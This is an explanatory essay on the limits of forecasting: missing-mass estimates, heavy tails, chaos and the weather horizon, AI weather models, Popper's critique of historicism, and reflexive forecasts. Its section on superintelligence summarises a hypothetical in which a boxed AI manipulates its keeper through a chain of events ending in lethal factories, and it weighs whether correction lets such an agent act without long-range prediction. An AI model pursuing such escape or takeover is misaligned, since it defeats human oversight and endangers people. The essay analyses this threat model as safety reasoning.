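Sometimes a record of past surprises can supply the number. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked on it at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. In biology, scientists use such estimates to judge how many more genomes they must sequence to find a given share of genetic variation. The formula, as *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) sets it out, is

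chance that the next event is of an unseen kind ≈ n₁ ÷ N,

where N is the number of events so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a health agency has sorted 200 outbreaks of disease by cause, and 30 causes appear once each. The estimate is 30 ÷ 200, or 15%.

We can see why this works by removing each of the 200 outbreaks from the record in turn and checking whether its cause appears among the other 199. The removed outbreak looks new in exactly 30 of the 200 trials, because only 30 causes appear just once in the full record.

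The estimate assumes that each event is drawn independently from the same unchanging mix, like a ball taken from an urn and then put back. Under this assumption, *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) finds an expected squared error of at most about 0.61 ÷ N for N events. For 200 events, the typical error is therefore at most about 5.5 percentage points, which is tolerable for a chance of 15%. But if the true chance is one in ten thousand, an estimate can be very close in percentage points and still wrong by a large factor. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method is reliable in this proportional sense for every distribution.

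The 15% is also the combined probability of all unseen causes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) notes that most results in this field cover only that total, not the probability of each unseen outcome. The agency learns that a new cause is fairly likely next time, but not whether the disease will be mild or deadly.

Outbreaks satisfy the conditions only roughly, since one can set off another and changes in farming and travel alter the mix. Inventions do not satisfy them at all. The aeroplane, like any invention, can be invented only once, so each invention is a kind seen once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next will be of a new kind. If we sort the same inventions into a few broad kinds with many members each, such as "transport" and "medicine", the formula gives zero. The method needs kinds that can recur and a way of sorting them that people chose for other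 reasons.

### Black swans and heavy tails

Nassim Nicholas Taleb made unforeseen events a popular subject with *The Black Swan* (2007). He calls an event a black swan if it lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme effect, and seems explicable once it has happened. Europeans had taken it for granted that all swans were white until Dutch sailors saw black ones in Western Australia in 1697.

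An event can be a black swan for one observer and not for another. In Taleb's best-known illustration, a farmer feeds a turkey for a thousand days. The turkey grows more confident of its safety each day, and the butcher's arrival surprises only the turkey. Taleb refused to call the covid-19 pandemic a black swan because he and others had warned that such a pandemic could happen. When officials say that nobody could have foreseen an event, they often mean only that they had not listed it themselves.

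Some of the events that interest Taleb are of a familiar kind but far larger than any before. They occur where a quantity is heavy-tailed, which means that very large values, though rare, are common enough to make up much of the total. Human height is not like this. If the tallest man alive joins a group of 100 others, the average rises by less than a centimetre. Flood damage can behave very differently. Suppose every flood costs at least $1 million, and the share of floods that cost more than x million dollars is

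P(X > x) = 1/x.

One flood in a hundred then costs more than $100 million, and one in a thousand costs more than $1 billion. The average recorded cost tends to rise as the record lengthens, because eventually a flood costs far more than most of those before it. In theory, the average can rise without limit. Real damage cannot exceed the value of everything a flood could reach, but if that value is far above any damage yet recorded, the past average is still a poor guide to future damage.

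Now compare a long record of past floods with an equal number of future ones, assuming that nothing about the floods changes. The worst future flood is as likely as not to exceed the worst past one. The same is true of the tallest man in two groups of equal size, but the new tallest man will beat the old one by a few centimetres at most. For these floods, the chance that the new record is at least c times the old one is about

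1 ÷ (1 + c),

which gives one in three for a flood twice as costly and one in eleven for a flood ten times as costly.

The forecaster in this example has listed every possible flood size, so she has not missed any outcome. She is uncertain about the shape of the tail because her only evidence for it is the few largest floods. If the share of floods above x million were 1/x² instead, the chance of a tenfold record would fall from one in eleven to one in 101. A short record may not show which formula is right.

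### Five questions to ask of a forecast

Good Judgment's *Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting* advises forecasters to ignore both easy "clocklike" questions and impenetrable "cloud-like" ones, and to work on those in between. That requires some way of telling them apart. A forecaster can ask:

1. Can I list the outcomes, at a useful level of detail, without leaving a large share for "something else"? If not, the answer is unforeseeable at that level of detail. She can ask a broader question and try again.
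2. Is there a reference class, meaning a group of past cases similar enough to supply a frequency? If not, she is dealing with what Knight called uncertainty.
3. Do methods with different data and assumptions give similar answers? If they don't, she should state a range at least as wide as their disagreement.
4. Does the answer stay the same when she words the question differently without changing its meaning? If it moves, part of her number comes from the wording.
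5. Has anyone beaten a simple baseline on such questions this far ahead? If not, she should stay close to the baseline, if there is one.

Large earthquakes are uncertain, but forecasters can estimate their probability. In 2016 the United States Geological Survey gave a 72% chance of at least one earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the San Francisco Bay Area between 2014 and 2043. Forecasters can define such an event clearly by its magnitude and place, and they can calculate frequencies from past earthquakes. Geologists who date old ruptures in trenches can check their results against satellite measurements of how fast the ground is moving. The 72% estimate is useful for setting building standards, but forecasters should not expect to predict the date of a single earthquake. In the 1980s the Survey's scientists expected one of about magnitude 6 at Parkfield, California, by 1993, and it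 came in 2004.

Canada's prime minister in 2051 is almost certainly alive now, so a census would contain the name, but nobody can pick it out. It is much easier to describe the person. Every prime minister since 1867 has led the Liberals or a party in the Conservative line, and they have taken office at ages from 39 to 74. The forecaster lacks detail within outcomes she already knows. Steele and Stefánsson call filling in such detail "refinement" and distinguish it from "expansion", in which a person discovers a possibility that was on none of her lists.

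The five questions give mixed answers for the arrival date of human-level AI. The possible outcomes are easy to list, since they are just years and "never". But people disagree about what would count as human-level, and there are no earlier arrivals from which to calculate a frequency. Comparisons with past technologies, extrapolations of current trends and surveys of experts can give very different dates, and survey answers shift with the wording. Forecasters can't build a track record on an event that happens at most once, although they can build one on nearer milestones. The date is therefore uncertain rather than unforeseeable, and forecasters can defend a wide range of years but not a precise one.

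Forecasters cannot list the institutions that would follow human-level AI. Someone in 1780 who tried to list the institutions of an industrial world might have included banks, factories and parliaments, but probably not a United Nations panel on the climate. As Steele and Stefánsson note, even the early industrialists were unaware that their methods could change the climate. The transitions to farming and industry are the nearest precedents, and two cases are too few to estimate how often a given outcome occurs.

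A broader question, such as whether courts will still settle disputes between companies, passes the first step because it has only two answers, but so does any question the forecaster reduces to yes or no. Centuries of evidence suggest that courts will survive, but all of it comes from a world without human-level AI. The forecaster has to judge whether that evidence still applies, because the five questions do not settle it.

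A detailed list of outcomes can look complete when it isn't. Before 2011, Japan's official assessments for the coast off Tohoku allowed for earthquakes of about magnitude 8, but the one that struck that March had a magnitude of about 9. The assessors had a long record and a well-defined scale, and would have said their list was complete.

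## How small errors grow until prediction fails

A forecaster can know every possible outcome and the exact laws and still fail, because she never knows the starting state exactly. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, discovered how much this matters around 1961, while running a simple weather model on an early computer. To repeat part of a run, he typed in numbers from a printout. According to the American Physical Society, the computer had stored .506127, but the printout showed only .506. Lorenz assumed the difference was too small to matter. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

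Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, found the same behaviour in a much simpler set of equations for a fluid heated from below. He concluded that when a system's motion stays within bounds but never repeats itself, slightly different starting states can ordinarily evolve into considerably different ones. Scientists now call such systems chaotic. They are not random, since the same starting numbers always give the same result. This sensitivity to starting states is popularly called the butterfly effect, after a 1972 paper in which Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas (title quoted in RealClimate's *Butterflies, tornadoes and climate modelling*, 2008).

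### Why better measurement gains so little

Physics Today's *Chaos at fifty* describes the quantitative mark of chaos as an exponentially growing distance between nearby states. While the error is small, it follows on average

d(t) = d₀e^(kt),

where d₀ is the error at the start, t is the time since then, and k is the growth rate. Let D be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d(t) equal to D and solving for t gives

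t = (1/k) ln(D/d₀).

The prediction horizon is the time it takes for the error to grow so large that the forecast no longer beats a simple baseline. If errors double every two days, halving the starting error extends the horizon by two days. Cutting the starting error to a tenth adds 6.6 days, and gaining another 6.6 days requires cutting it to a hundredth of its original size.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, applies this to a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm. The gaps between the discs, L, are at least 5 cm. If two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit a disc at slightly different angles because its surface is curved.

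If θ is the angle between a ball's path and a line from the disc's centre to the point of impact, the two values of θ differ by d/(R cos θ). The bounce doubles this difference, so the balls leave on paths that spread apart. By the time they reach the next disc, the gap between them is at least

2Ld/(R cos θ) ≥ (2L/R)d = 5d.

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ metres) grows to 2.4 cm. If one ball hit the centre of a disc, the other would miss the disc. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces (ln 1000 ÷ ln 5).

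Heninger argues that quantum mechanics rules out even this improvement, because fixing the ball's position more precisely than an atom's width makes its speed less certain. That limit is too strict for a steel ball of 80 grams. A rough calculation puts the quantum limit for such a ball near 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would allow about 22 bounces, though heat and the ball's rough surface would limit prediction long before that. His main point still holds, because even knowing the starting position ten million times more precisely would not let the player predict a full minute of pinball.

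### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The formula above puts no upper limit on the horizon, because each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days. The real atmosphere may have a limit, because it contains motions of many sizes, from gusts to storm systems thousands of kilometres across, and the smaller ones change faster. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that errors in the small motions spread to the large ones so quickly that no observer could tell such a system from a random one.

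The argument depends on a sum, which the slides of ECMWF's *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017) set out. Suppose an error needs a certain time to spread from motions of one size to motions twice as large. With the mix of large and small motions that Lorenz assumed, each step takes about 0.63 times as long as the step after it. If the last and largest step takes five days, an error that starts at the smallest imaginable scale needs

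5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

to reach the largest scale. A forecaster whose observations leave only the last four steps has 11.4 days. If she observes motions 64 times smaller, so that ten steps remain, she has 13.4 days and almost nothing left to gain. The five days are only an illustration, but the sum is finite whenever small motions carry enough energy. If their energy fell off more steeply, the steps would not get shorter and the horizon could grow without limit.

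Meteorologists have criticised Lorenz's 1969 model. The main objection, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow while emphasising results for a different kind of turbulence. Jule Charney and colleagues had already reached the figure of two weeks in 1966, by extrapolating from an early atmospheric model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) himself pointed out that the theory guarantees an eventual loss of predictability without giving its rate, so the two-week figure is an estimate from simulations.

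Newer simulations give similar figures. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a physics-based model many times from almost identical starting states, shrinking the differences between those states from today's measurement uncertainty to a thousandth of it. The forecast horizon lengthened steadily until the differences reached about a tenth of today's uncertainty, as the exponential formula implies. Further reductions extended it less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much error one tolerates, and other simulations give about 15 to 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. All these figures are for detailed weather at a given time, and probabilistic forecasts can retain some skill for longer.

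Today's forecasts often fail because they start with errors in the broadest weather patterns. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied sets of forecasts for two winter storms and found that the largest starting errors were in these patterns. Better observations can still reduce such errors.

### What machine-learning weather models have shown

Machine-learning weather models learn from decades of past weather to predict the next few hours, instead of solving the equations of physics. To forecast further ahead, they use each prediction as the input for the next. One such model, *GraphCast* (2022), produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Its developers reported that it beat the most accurate conventional single forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures.

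In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast to challenge the two-week limit. They ran a forecast from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared it with what happened, and worked backward through the network to find which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process many times over longer and longer periods.

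For 732 starting times in 2020, changing the starting state by about as much as ordinary measurement errors cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In a smaller set of 61 forecasts computed at higher precision, useful skill lasted 27.5 days and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

Nobody can forecast this way, because the method needs the future weather as an input. Vonich and Hakim present the result as evidence that suitable starting states exist. But a change to the starting state can also compensate for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

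A follow-up by Vonich and Hakim (2026), *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, casts more doubt on their first result. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast instead. Over 36 starting dates, this cut the ten-day error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. That two such different adjustments reduced the error by similar amounts suggests that some of the improvement may come from fitting the method to one known sequence of weather. They now say they are uncertain whether the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit.

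These models may also fail to reproduce how real errors grow. Selz and Craig tested six of them with tiny differences in the starting state, and none behaved consistently like the physics-based model. Results from some implied that better measurement could extend forecasts forever. Others showed a limit, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models the noise disappeared when the researchers used a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and likewise found that the rapid early growth of very small errors was missing, although errors did spread to larger scales.

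*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the accuracy of AI weather models and their lack of a butterfly effect to coarse training data. The data leave out most small, fast motions, so the models learn the average influence of those motions but not how they amplify errors. A version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps had useful skill for 9.3 days and no butterfly effect. Another version, which uses one-hour steps, showed rapid error growth but had useful skill for only two days. This comparison alone is weak evidence, because taking 24 steps a day also gives a model's own mistakes more chances to accumulate. But the same pattern appeared when the team trained identical networks on more and less complete data from a small artificial system.

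This gap matters little for everyday forecasts, because their starting errors are already large. It matters more for the 30-day experiment, because a starting state that tracks the weather for a month is easier to find in a model where tiny errors grow slowly. Vonich and Hakim argued in their first paper that they had matched the real atmosphere, not just another run of the model. Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that a machine-learning model can disagree with a physics-based model without being wrong. The two-week estimate still has better support, but nobody can check it by restarting the real atmosphere with a slightly different wind.

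### Why the climate can be predictable when the weather is not

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting value makes later individual values unpredictable but can leave the long-run average predictable. One example is a sequence that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Sequences starting from 0.3 and 0.3001 stay close for several steps, but after twelve they are at about 0.55 and 0.15. Over many thousands of steps, both still average about 0.5. That average depends on the rule, and changing the 4 to 3.9 shifts it for both sequences.

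Weather forecasters rely on the starting state of the atmosphere, but chaos makes that information less useful with each day further ahead they predict. Climate forecasters mostly estimate how average weather responds to sunlight, the seas and greenhouse gases. In January, anyone can predict that July will be warmer in Paris, because the seasons depend on the tilt of the Earth, which the weather does not alter.

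*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes two cases in which even averages may be unpredictable. A system's statistics may change unpredictably over time, or the system may settle into one of several lasting patterns depending on how it starts. In the second case, a forecaster might know the average temperature if an ocean current keeps flowing and if it shuts down, without knowing which to expect.

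### Chaos as a limit on superhuman intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would prevent even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory from foreseeing everything. It would still be subject to the laws of physics, so it could not measure anything perfectly, and a chaotic system amplifies whatever error remains. Better instruments would therefore let it predict only slightly further ahead. In tasks that depend on predicting a chaotic system far ahead, its skill would have a limit, which may be close to the human level.

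AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a story in which an AI system confined to a box says something to its keeper that slightly changes the keeper's tone with the next person he meets. That change sets off a chain of events that ends with factories capable of killing everyone. If any link in the chain depends on chaos, no intelligence could plan the whole sequence in advance.

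Some measurement error almost certainly always remains, but it is harder to show that chaos amplifies this error in the systems that matter most. Mathematicians can prove that it does in idealised pinball, and there is good evidence for it in many fluids. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, with errors growing in under a second, but they can also behave regularly. In recordings of a whole brain, chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. People predict one another well enough to keep appointments, so chaos in the brain cannot make all behaviour unpredictable.

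The weakest step in the argument is from "cannot predict" to "cannot achieve", because an agent that can intervene needs to predict only as far as its next correction. If a player could measure the pinball's position to an atom's width and nudge it back on course after every five bounces, the error would grow 3,125-fold between corrections, to about 0.0003 millimetres, and she could keep the ball in play indefinitely. AI Impacts accepts that people could steer the weather to some extent in this way, for example by seeding clouds and adjusting their plan daily. Steering requires access to the system, fast measurements and enough force, so an agent with no access to the outside world could not use this method on the weather.

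An agent can also stay away from chaos. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to them. Heninger treats this as evidence that prediction has a limit, since the players gain by avoiding what they cannot predict. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replied that control usually works this way. Another commenter, discussing *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* on the same forum, argued that a capable system asked to solve a problem would make plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable.

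These replies don't remove the limit on prediction, but they make it less reassuring. An AI system could be far better than people at chess, engineering or persuasion without being able to forecast next month's rain. AI Impacts itself doubts that people using narrow AI tools could compete effectively with a superintelligence. Its argument counts against long plans in which every step must go exactly as expected, but much less against plans that allow for correction.

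### From weather to history

On 8 November 1939, a bomb exploded in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left. He had given a speech there and usually flew back to Berlin, but because of fog he had arranged to take a train, so he left early. If the two-week limit is right, no one could have known in September that there would be fog that evening, whatever they knew about German politics. Some historical events depend on the weather, so they must be at least as hard to forecast as the weather.

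This does not show that all of history is chaotic. To use the error-growth formula, a forecaster needs a growth rate and a way to measure the distance between two states of the world. For pinball she can calculate both, and for the atmosphere she can estimate them by running a model twice. For history she has no equations and only one course of events. Small differences may grow, as they might have in Munich, or they may die out, just as a delayed train usually makes no noticeable difference a year later.

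The success of climate forecasts does not show that the broad course of history is predictable. Physicists know that an atmosphere with more greenhouse gas will retain more heat, whichever storms occur. Historians have few relationships that dependable, and institutions and technology can change the ones they have. Individual accidents still have little effect on some totals, such as the number of 60-year-olds in a country 20 years from now. Chaos could plausibly explain why forecasts of wars and revolutions fail, but a record of forecasts getting less accurate the further ahead they look cannot confirm this, because new inventions and people's reactions to forecasts could produce the same decline.

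## Why people cannot fully predict their own discoveries and reactions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history because nobody can predict what people will discover. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates this with the failed prediction of Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist. Malthus argued in 1798 that population tends to grow faster than the food supply, so hunger would always return to hold it down. The world now has about eight times as many people as it did then, and most of them eat better. Malthus could not allow for synthetic fertiliser or modern plant breeding because nobody had invented them.

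Popper had briefly been a Marxist in his youth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Germany's annexation of his native Austria in 1938 turned him towards political philosophy. He opposed what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists should predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he condensed his case into five steps:

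1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are pursuing an impossible aim.

Popper immediately added that the argument rules out predicting historical developments only to the extent that new knowledge may influence them. Economists, for example, can still predict that something will happen under certain conditions. He called the argument's second step decisive and thought it convincing in itself, because if knowledge really grows, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow".

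### Predicting one's own results

Popper admitted that this remark was not a proof. He published a formal proof in *The Open Universe* (1982). According to Vaden Masrani's essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper credited the technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950. In a summary quoted in the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper says the proof shows that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

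Suppose a computer starts a long calculation at noon and will finish at six. To predict the answer at one o'clock, it would need to have the answer by then. If no shorter method exists, it has to wait until six. A faster computer might get the answer by three and so predict what the slower one will print. But Popper applied his claim to whole societies as well as to single predictors. If both computers belong to the same society, that society gets the answer at three, and nobody in it had the answer before then. A teacher can predict what her pupils will know by the summer because she already knows it, but nobody already knows what humanity as a whole will learn.

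A predictor that acts on its own forecasts can also make them false. Suppose someone connects a computer to a lamp so that the lamp turns off whenever the computer predicts "on" and turns on whenever it predicts "off". Every prediction the computer makes about the lamp will be false, however good its program is. An observer who knows the program can easily predict the lamp's state, as long as they don't tell the computer.

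Neither problem prevents a predictor from knowing something about its future results. A pupil multiplying 48,317 by 90,265 can see at a glance that the answer will end in 5 and be a little over 4.3 billion, before she works out that it is 4,361,334,005. Popper's claim is therefore convincing for complete predictions of new knowledge, but much less so for partial ones.

### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

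The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre makes the same point with a story he credits to Popper. Two people are talking in the Old Stone Age, and one predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. Anyone who predicts a radically new idea in full must already have it.

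People have predicted inventions, which is an obvious objection to MacIntyre's argument. Jules Verne wrote about flying machines, and the myth of Icarus is far older. MacIntyre replies that a flying machine is new but not radically new, because anyone who knows what a bird is and what a machine is can combine the two ideas. He adds that his argument concerns only predictions with rational grounds, not lucky guesses.

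This reply makes MacIntyre's claim hard to test. A sceptic could say that even the wheel only combines a rolling log with a sledge. If every foreseen invention counts as a combination of old ideas, no example could refute the claim, and a forecaster in 2026 cannot tell which of the next century's ideas will count as radical.

MacIntyre also argues from a theorem Alonzo Church proved in 1936: in any system rich enough to express arithmetic, no mechanical procedure can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could identify even some of the unproved statements that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This does not follow, because the theorem excludes only a procedure that is right about every statement, and a program could still be right about many of them. Nor does the theorem rule out a probabilistic forecast, such as a mathematician's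 estimate that a colleague has an 80% chance of proving a certain conjecture by 2036.

In *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), MacIntyre argued that scientific explanation requires a kind of predictability that social events lack, so attempts to explain them scientifically must fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, replied that social science would then be impossible, and rejected his position. The wheel story is too narrow to support MacIntyre's conclusion, since most of what social scientists study, such as how a tax affects cigarette sales, does not depend on radically new ideas.

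### What people can know about a discovery in advance

A forecaster can often predict that a question will be answered without knowing the answer. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its scientists planned to read the sequence of human DNA within 15 years. They did not know the sequence, but they knew roughly how long it was and how to read it, and they announced the project's completion in 2003.

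Such forecasts are much less reliable when nobody has a method that works. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Seventy years later there was still no fusion power station. Bhabha could make a meaningful forecast without knowing how a fusion reactor would work, but it failed because he misjudged how hard the problem was.

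Forecasters can also predict the rate of progress without knowing its source. The costs of some technologies, such as solar panels, have fallen steadily enough for people to extrapolate them without knowing which change in the factory will bring the next reduction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, makes a similar case for AI. It argues that trends in computing power and scaling laws, the regular relationships between the resources spent on training an AI system and its performance, both provide real information about what is coming.

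Popper's second step is therefore true of the content of radically new knowledge, but too strong if it also covers whether and when an answer will arrive, or how fast a measured quantity will improve. Forecasters still have to work out how much a given forecast depends on that unpredictable content.

Suppose an event has probability a if people make a certain discovery and probability b if they do not. If p is the probability of the discovery, the probability of the event is

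pa + (1 − p)b,

which always lies between a and b. A forecaster who knows nothing about p can still give that range.

| Event by 2060 | Discovery | Chance with it (a) | Chance without it (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coastal city needs higher sea walls | A cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air | 90% | 95% |
| A country still burns coal for electricity | A cheap way to store electricity for months | 5% | 60% |

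These figures are only illustrative, but they show what Popper's phrase "to the extent" means in practice. Knowing nothing about the first discovery leaves a range of only five percentage points, because the sea responds slowly to what is in the air. Knowing nothing about the second leaves a range of 55 points, too wide for most purposes.

The calculation requires the forecaster to think of the discovery first. Malthus could hardly have asked what would happen to the food supply if chemists learned to make fertiliser out of air. Popper's argument is strongest when the forecaster is unaware of the possible discovery and so cannot write down a and b.

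### Laws, trends and a dispute about the far future

Popper also complained that historicists mistake trends for laws. A law of physics holds everywhere and always, while a trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. He wrote that the historicist cannot imagine those conditions changing.

Rozov (1997), in *An Apologia for Theoretical History*, answers that Popper misunderstood how natural scientists work and set too strict a standard for social science. Rozov thinks researchers should stop looking for one universal law of history and look instead for groups of more modest laws that hold in limited circumstances, and find the boundaries within which each trend operates. This is good advice for explaining the past, and it helps with forecasts within those boundaries, but new knowledge can move the boundaries. Malthus's relationship between land, food and people fitted many earlier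 societies quite well, but he could not have learned from studying them when it would stop holding.

More recently, Masrani has used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that the effects of present actions on the far future should weigh heavily in moral decisions. His main opponent in this dispute is Max Daniel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who had commented on an earlier essay in the same series.

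Daniel pointed out that planning for climate change also depends on things Popper would call unpredictable. How much harm warming does by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture, migration and government policy, yet few people conclude that planning for it is pointless. He argued that forecasting the climate and forecasting advanced AI differ only in degree. Popper allowed conditional predictions, and Daniel saw no reason why people who care about the far future could not make do with those. One of his examples was an estimate of when a computer as powerful as a human brain would reach a certain price if Moore's law continued.

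Masrani replied that climate forecasts differ in kind from AI forecasts, because climate scientists can use laws, such as the relationship between temperature and how much water vapour air can hold, while forecasters of AI have only trends. Trends stop. For example, a child who is one foot tall at age one and two feet tall at age two will not be fifty feet tall at age fifty.

Daniel and Masrani also disagreed about what went wrong in *The Population Bomb* (1968) and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), which warned of famine and collapse. Daniel blamed the habit of planning only around the parts of the future that look well defined, while Masrani blamed the extrapolation of trends as if they were laws. These diagnoses are compatible, because both books extrapolated measurable growth and gave too little weight to inventions that could not be measured.

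Masrani is right that physical laws make an important difference, but they cover only part of a climate forecast, since future emissions depend on people. He also weakens his own contrast in an appendix, where he follows the statistician Nate Silver in doubting detailed climate predictions 80 or 100 years ahead. Daniel more accurately describes the difference as one of degree, although it is large because no known law connects a given amount of computing power with the arrival of human-level AI.

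Masrani goes further and calls the statement that artificial general intelligence will arrive within 50 years completely nonsensical. Popper's argument does not support this. If nobody can predict how knowledge will grow, nobody can rule out that it will produce such a system within 50 years, and a planner who leaves out the possibility is predicting that it will not. This does not settle whether longtermism fails as an ethical view. Sandberg (2021) also argued, in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, that Popper's criticism goes too far in places.

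### People who hear the forecast

People also cannot fully predict their own decisions. A chess player who is still choosing between moving her knight and her bishop does not know which she will move. An observer may know, but MacIntyre argues that he still cannot fully predict her behavior, because he cannot predict his own undecided choices, and some of those will affect her.

This argument matters only where the observer has some influence. A demographer who estimates the number of pensioners in 2050 has almost no effect on that number. But a central bank's published inflation forecast may well affect inflation, because companies and trade unions read it before they set prices and make wage demands. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, traces much of the unpredictability of human events to people's interpretations of themselves, which are part of those events. A published forecast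 can change these interpretations. For example, depositors who read that their bank is in trouble may begin to see themselves as people who should withdraw their money.

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast on the event it forecasts. Popper called it the Oedipus effect, after the Greek king whose parents abandoned him because of a prophecy and so helped to bring it about. A forecast can also help prevent the event it predicts. McDonough suggests that Karl Marx's published theory that capitalism would collapse had this effect, since capitalists could read it and change their ways in time. Consistent with this, Otto von Bismarck's government introduced sickness insurance for German workers in 1883, partly to draw them away from socialism. But the reforms had many causes, and we cannot test how much difference Marx's books made.

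### When a public forecast can be correct

A forecast can be correct even when people react to it. In 1954 the social scientist Herbert Simon showed this for election polls that sway voters. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) treated reactions to forecasts more generally in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Their results depend on people responding continuously, which means that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome.

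For a single event, the proof is short. Let f be the published probability and g(f) the event's actual probability once people have reacted. The forecast is correct if

g(f) = f.

If publishing a forecast f makes the event's probability g(f), the forecast is off by g(f) − f. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, this gap cannot be negative when f is 0 or positive when f is 1. If people respond continuously, the gap changes without jumps as f rises from 0 to 1, so it must be zero for some f, and that forecast is correct. For several quantities at once, such as the votes of five parties, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

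Suppose an agency forecasts the chance of a traffic jam on a mountain road on holiday mornings, and some drivers stay at home if the figure is high. The chance of a jam after forecast f is

g(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f.

If the agency ignores the drivers' reaction and publishes 80%, the chance falls to 32%. The correct forecast f satisfies f = 0.8 − 0.6f, which gives f = 0.5. When the agency publishes 50%, just enough drivers stay at home to make the chance 50%.

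The agency could also find this figure by trial and error. If it publishes 32% for the next holiday because that was the actual chance last time, the chance will be about 61%. Publishing 61% gives 44%, and publishing 44% gives 54%. Each figure is about six-tenths as far from 50% as the one before. If the drivers reacted more strongly, so that the chance were 1 − f, 50% would still be correct, but the forecasts of an agency that started at 80% would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

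Suppose a health agency forecasts the chance that an epidemic will overwhelm the hospitals. The government closes schools if the published figure is above 50%, and otherwise does nothing. The chance is 90% if the schools stay open and 10% if they close.

| Published forecast | Government's response | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | Schools stay open | 90% |
| More than 50% | Schools close | 10% |

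No probability the agency could publish here is correct, because any figure up to 50% is too low and any figure above 50% is too high. This is true even if the agency knows everything about the disease and the government.

The agency can avoid this problem by making a conditional prediction, which Popper allowed. "90% if the schools stay open and 10% if they close" is correct whatever the government does. It is also more useful to the government than a single number, because it shows what closing the schools would achieve.

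A smoother response would also make a correct forecast possible. If the chance of overwhelmed hospitals fell steadily from 90% to 10% as the forecast rose from 45% to 55%, a forecast of 50% would be correct. Large crowds often respond more smoothly than governments do, because their members react at different forecast levels. Simon's result is therefore more likely to apply to forecasts of what millions of drivers will do than to forecasts of what one cabinet will do.

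### What the 1954 results leave open

Critics have questioned whether the mathematics fits real people. Voters come in whole numbers, so a vote share cannot change continuously. This could matter a great deal in a committee of three, but it matters little in a large electorate, where the share moves in such small steps that a forecast can be almost exactly right. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) rejects Simon's argument altogether and describes itself as a refutation.

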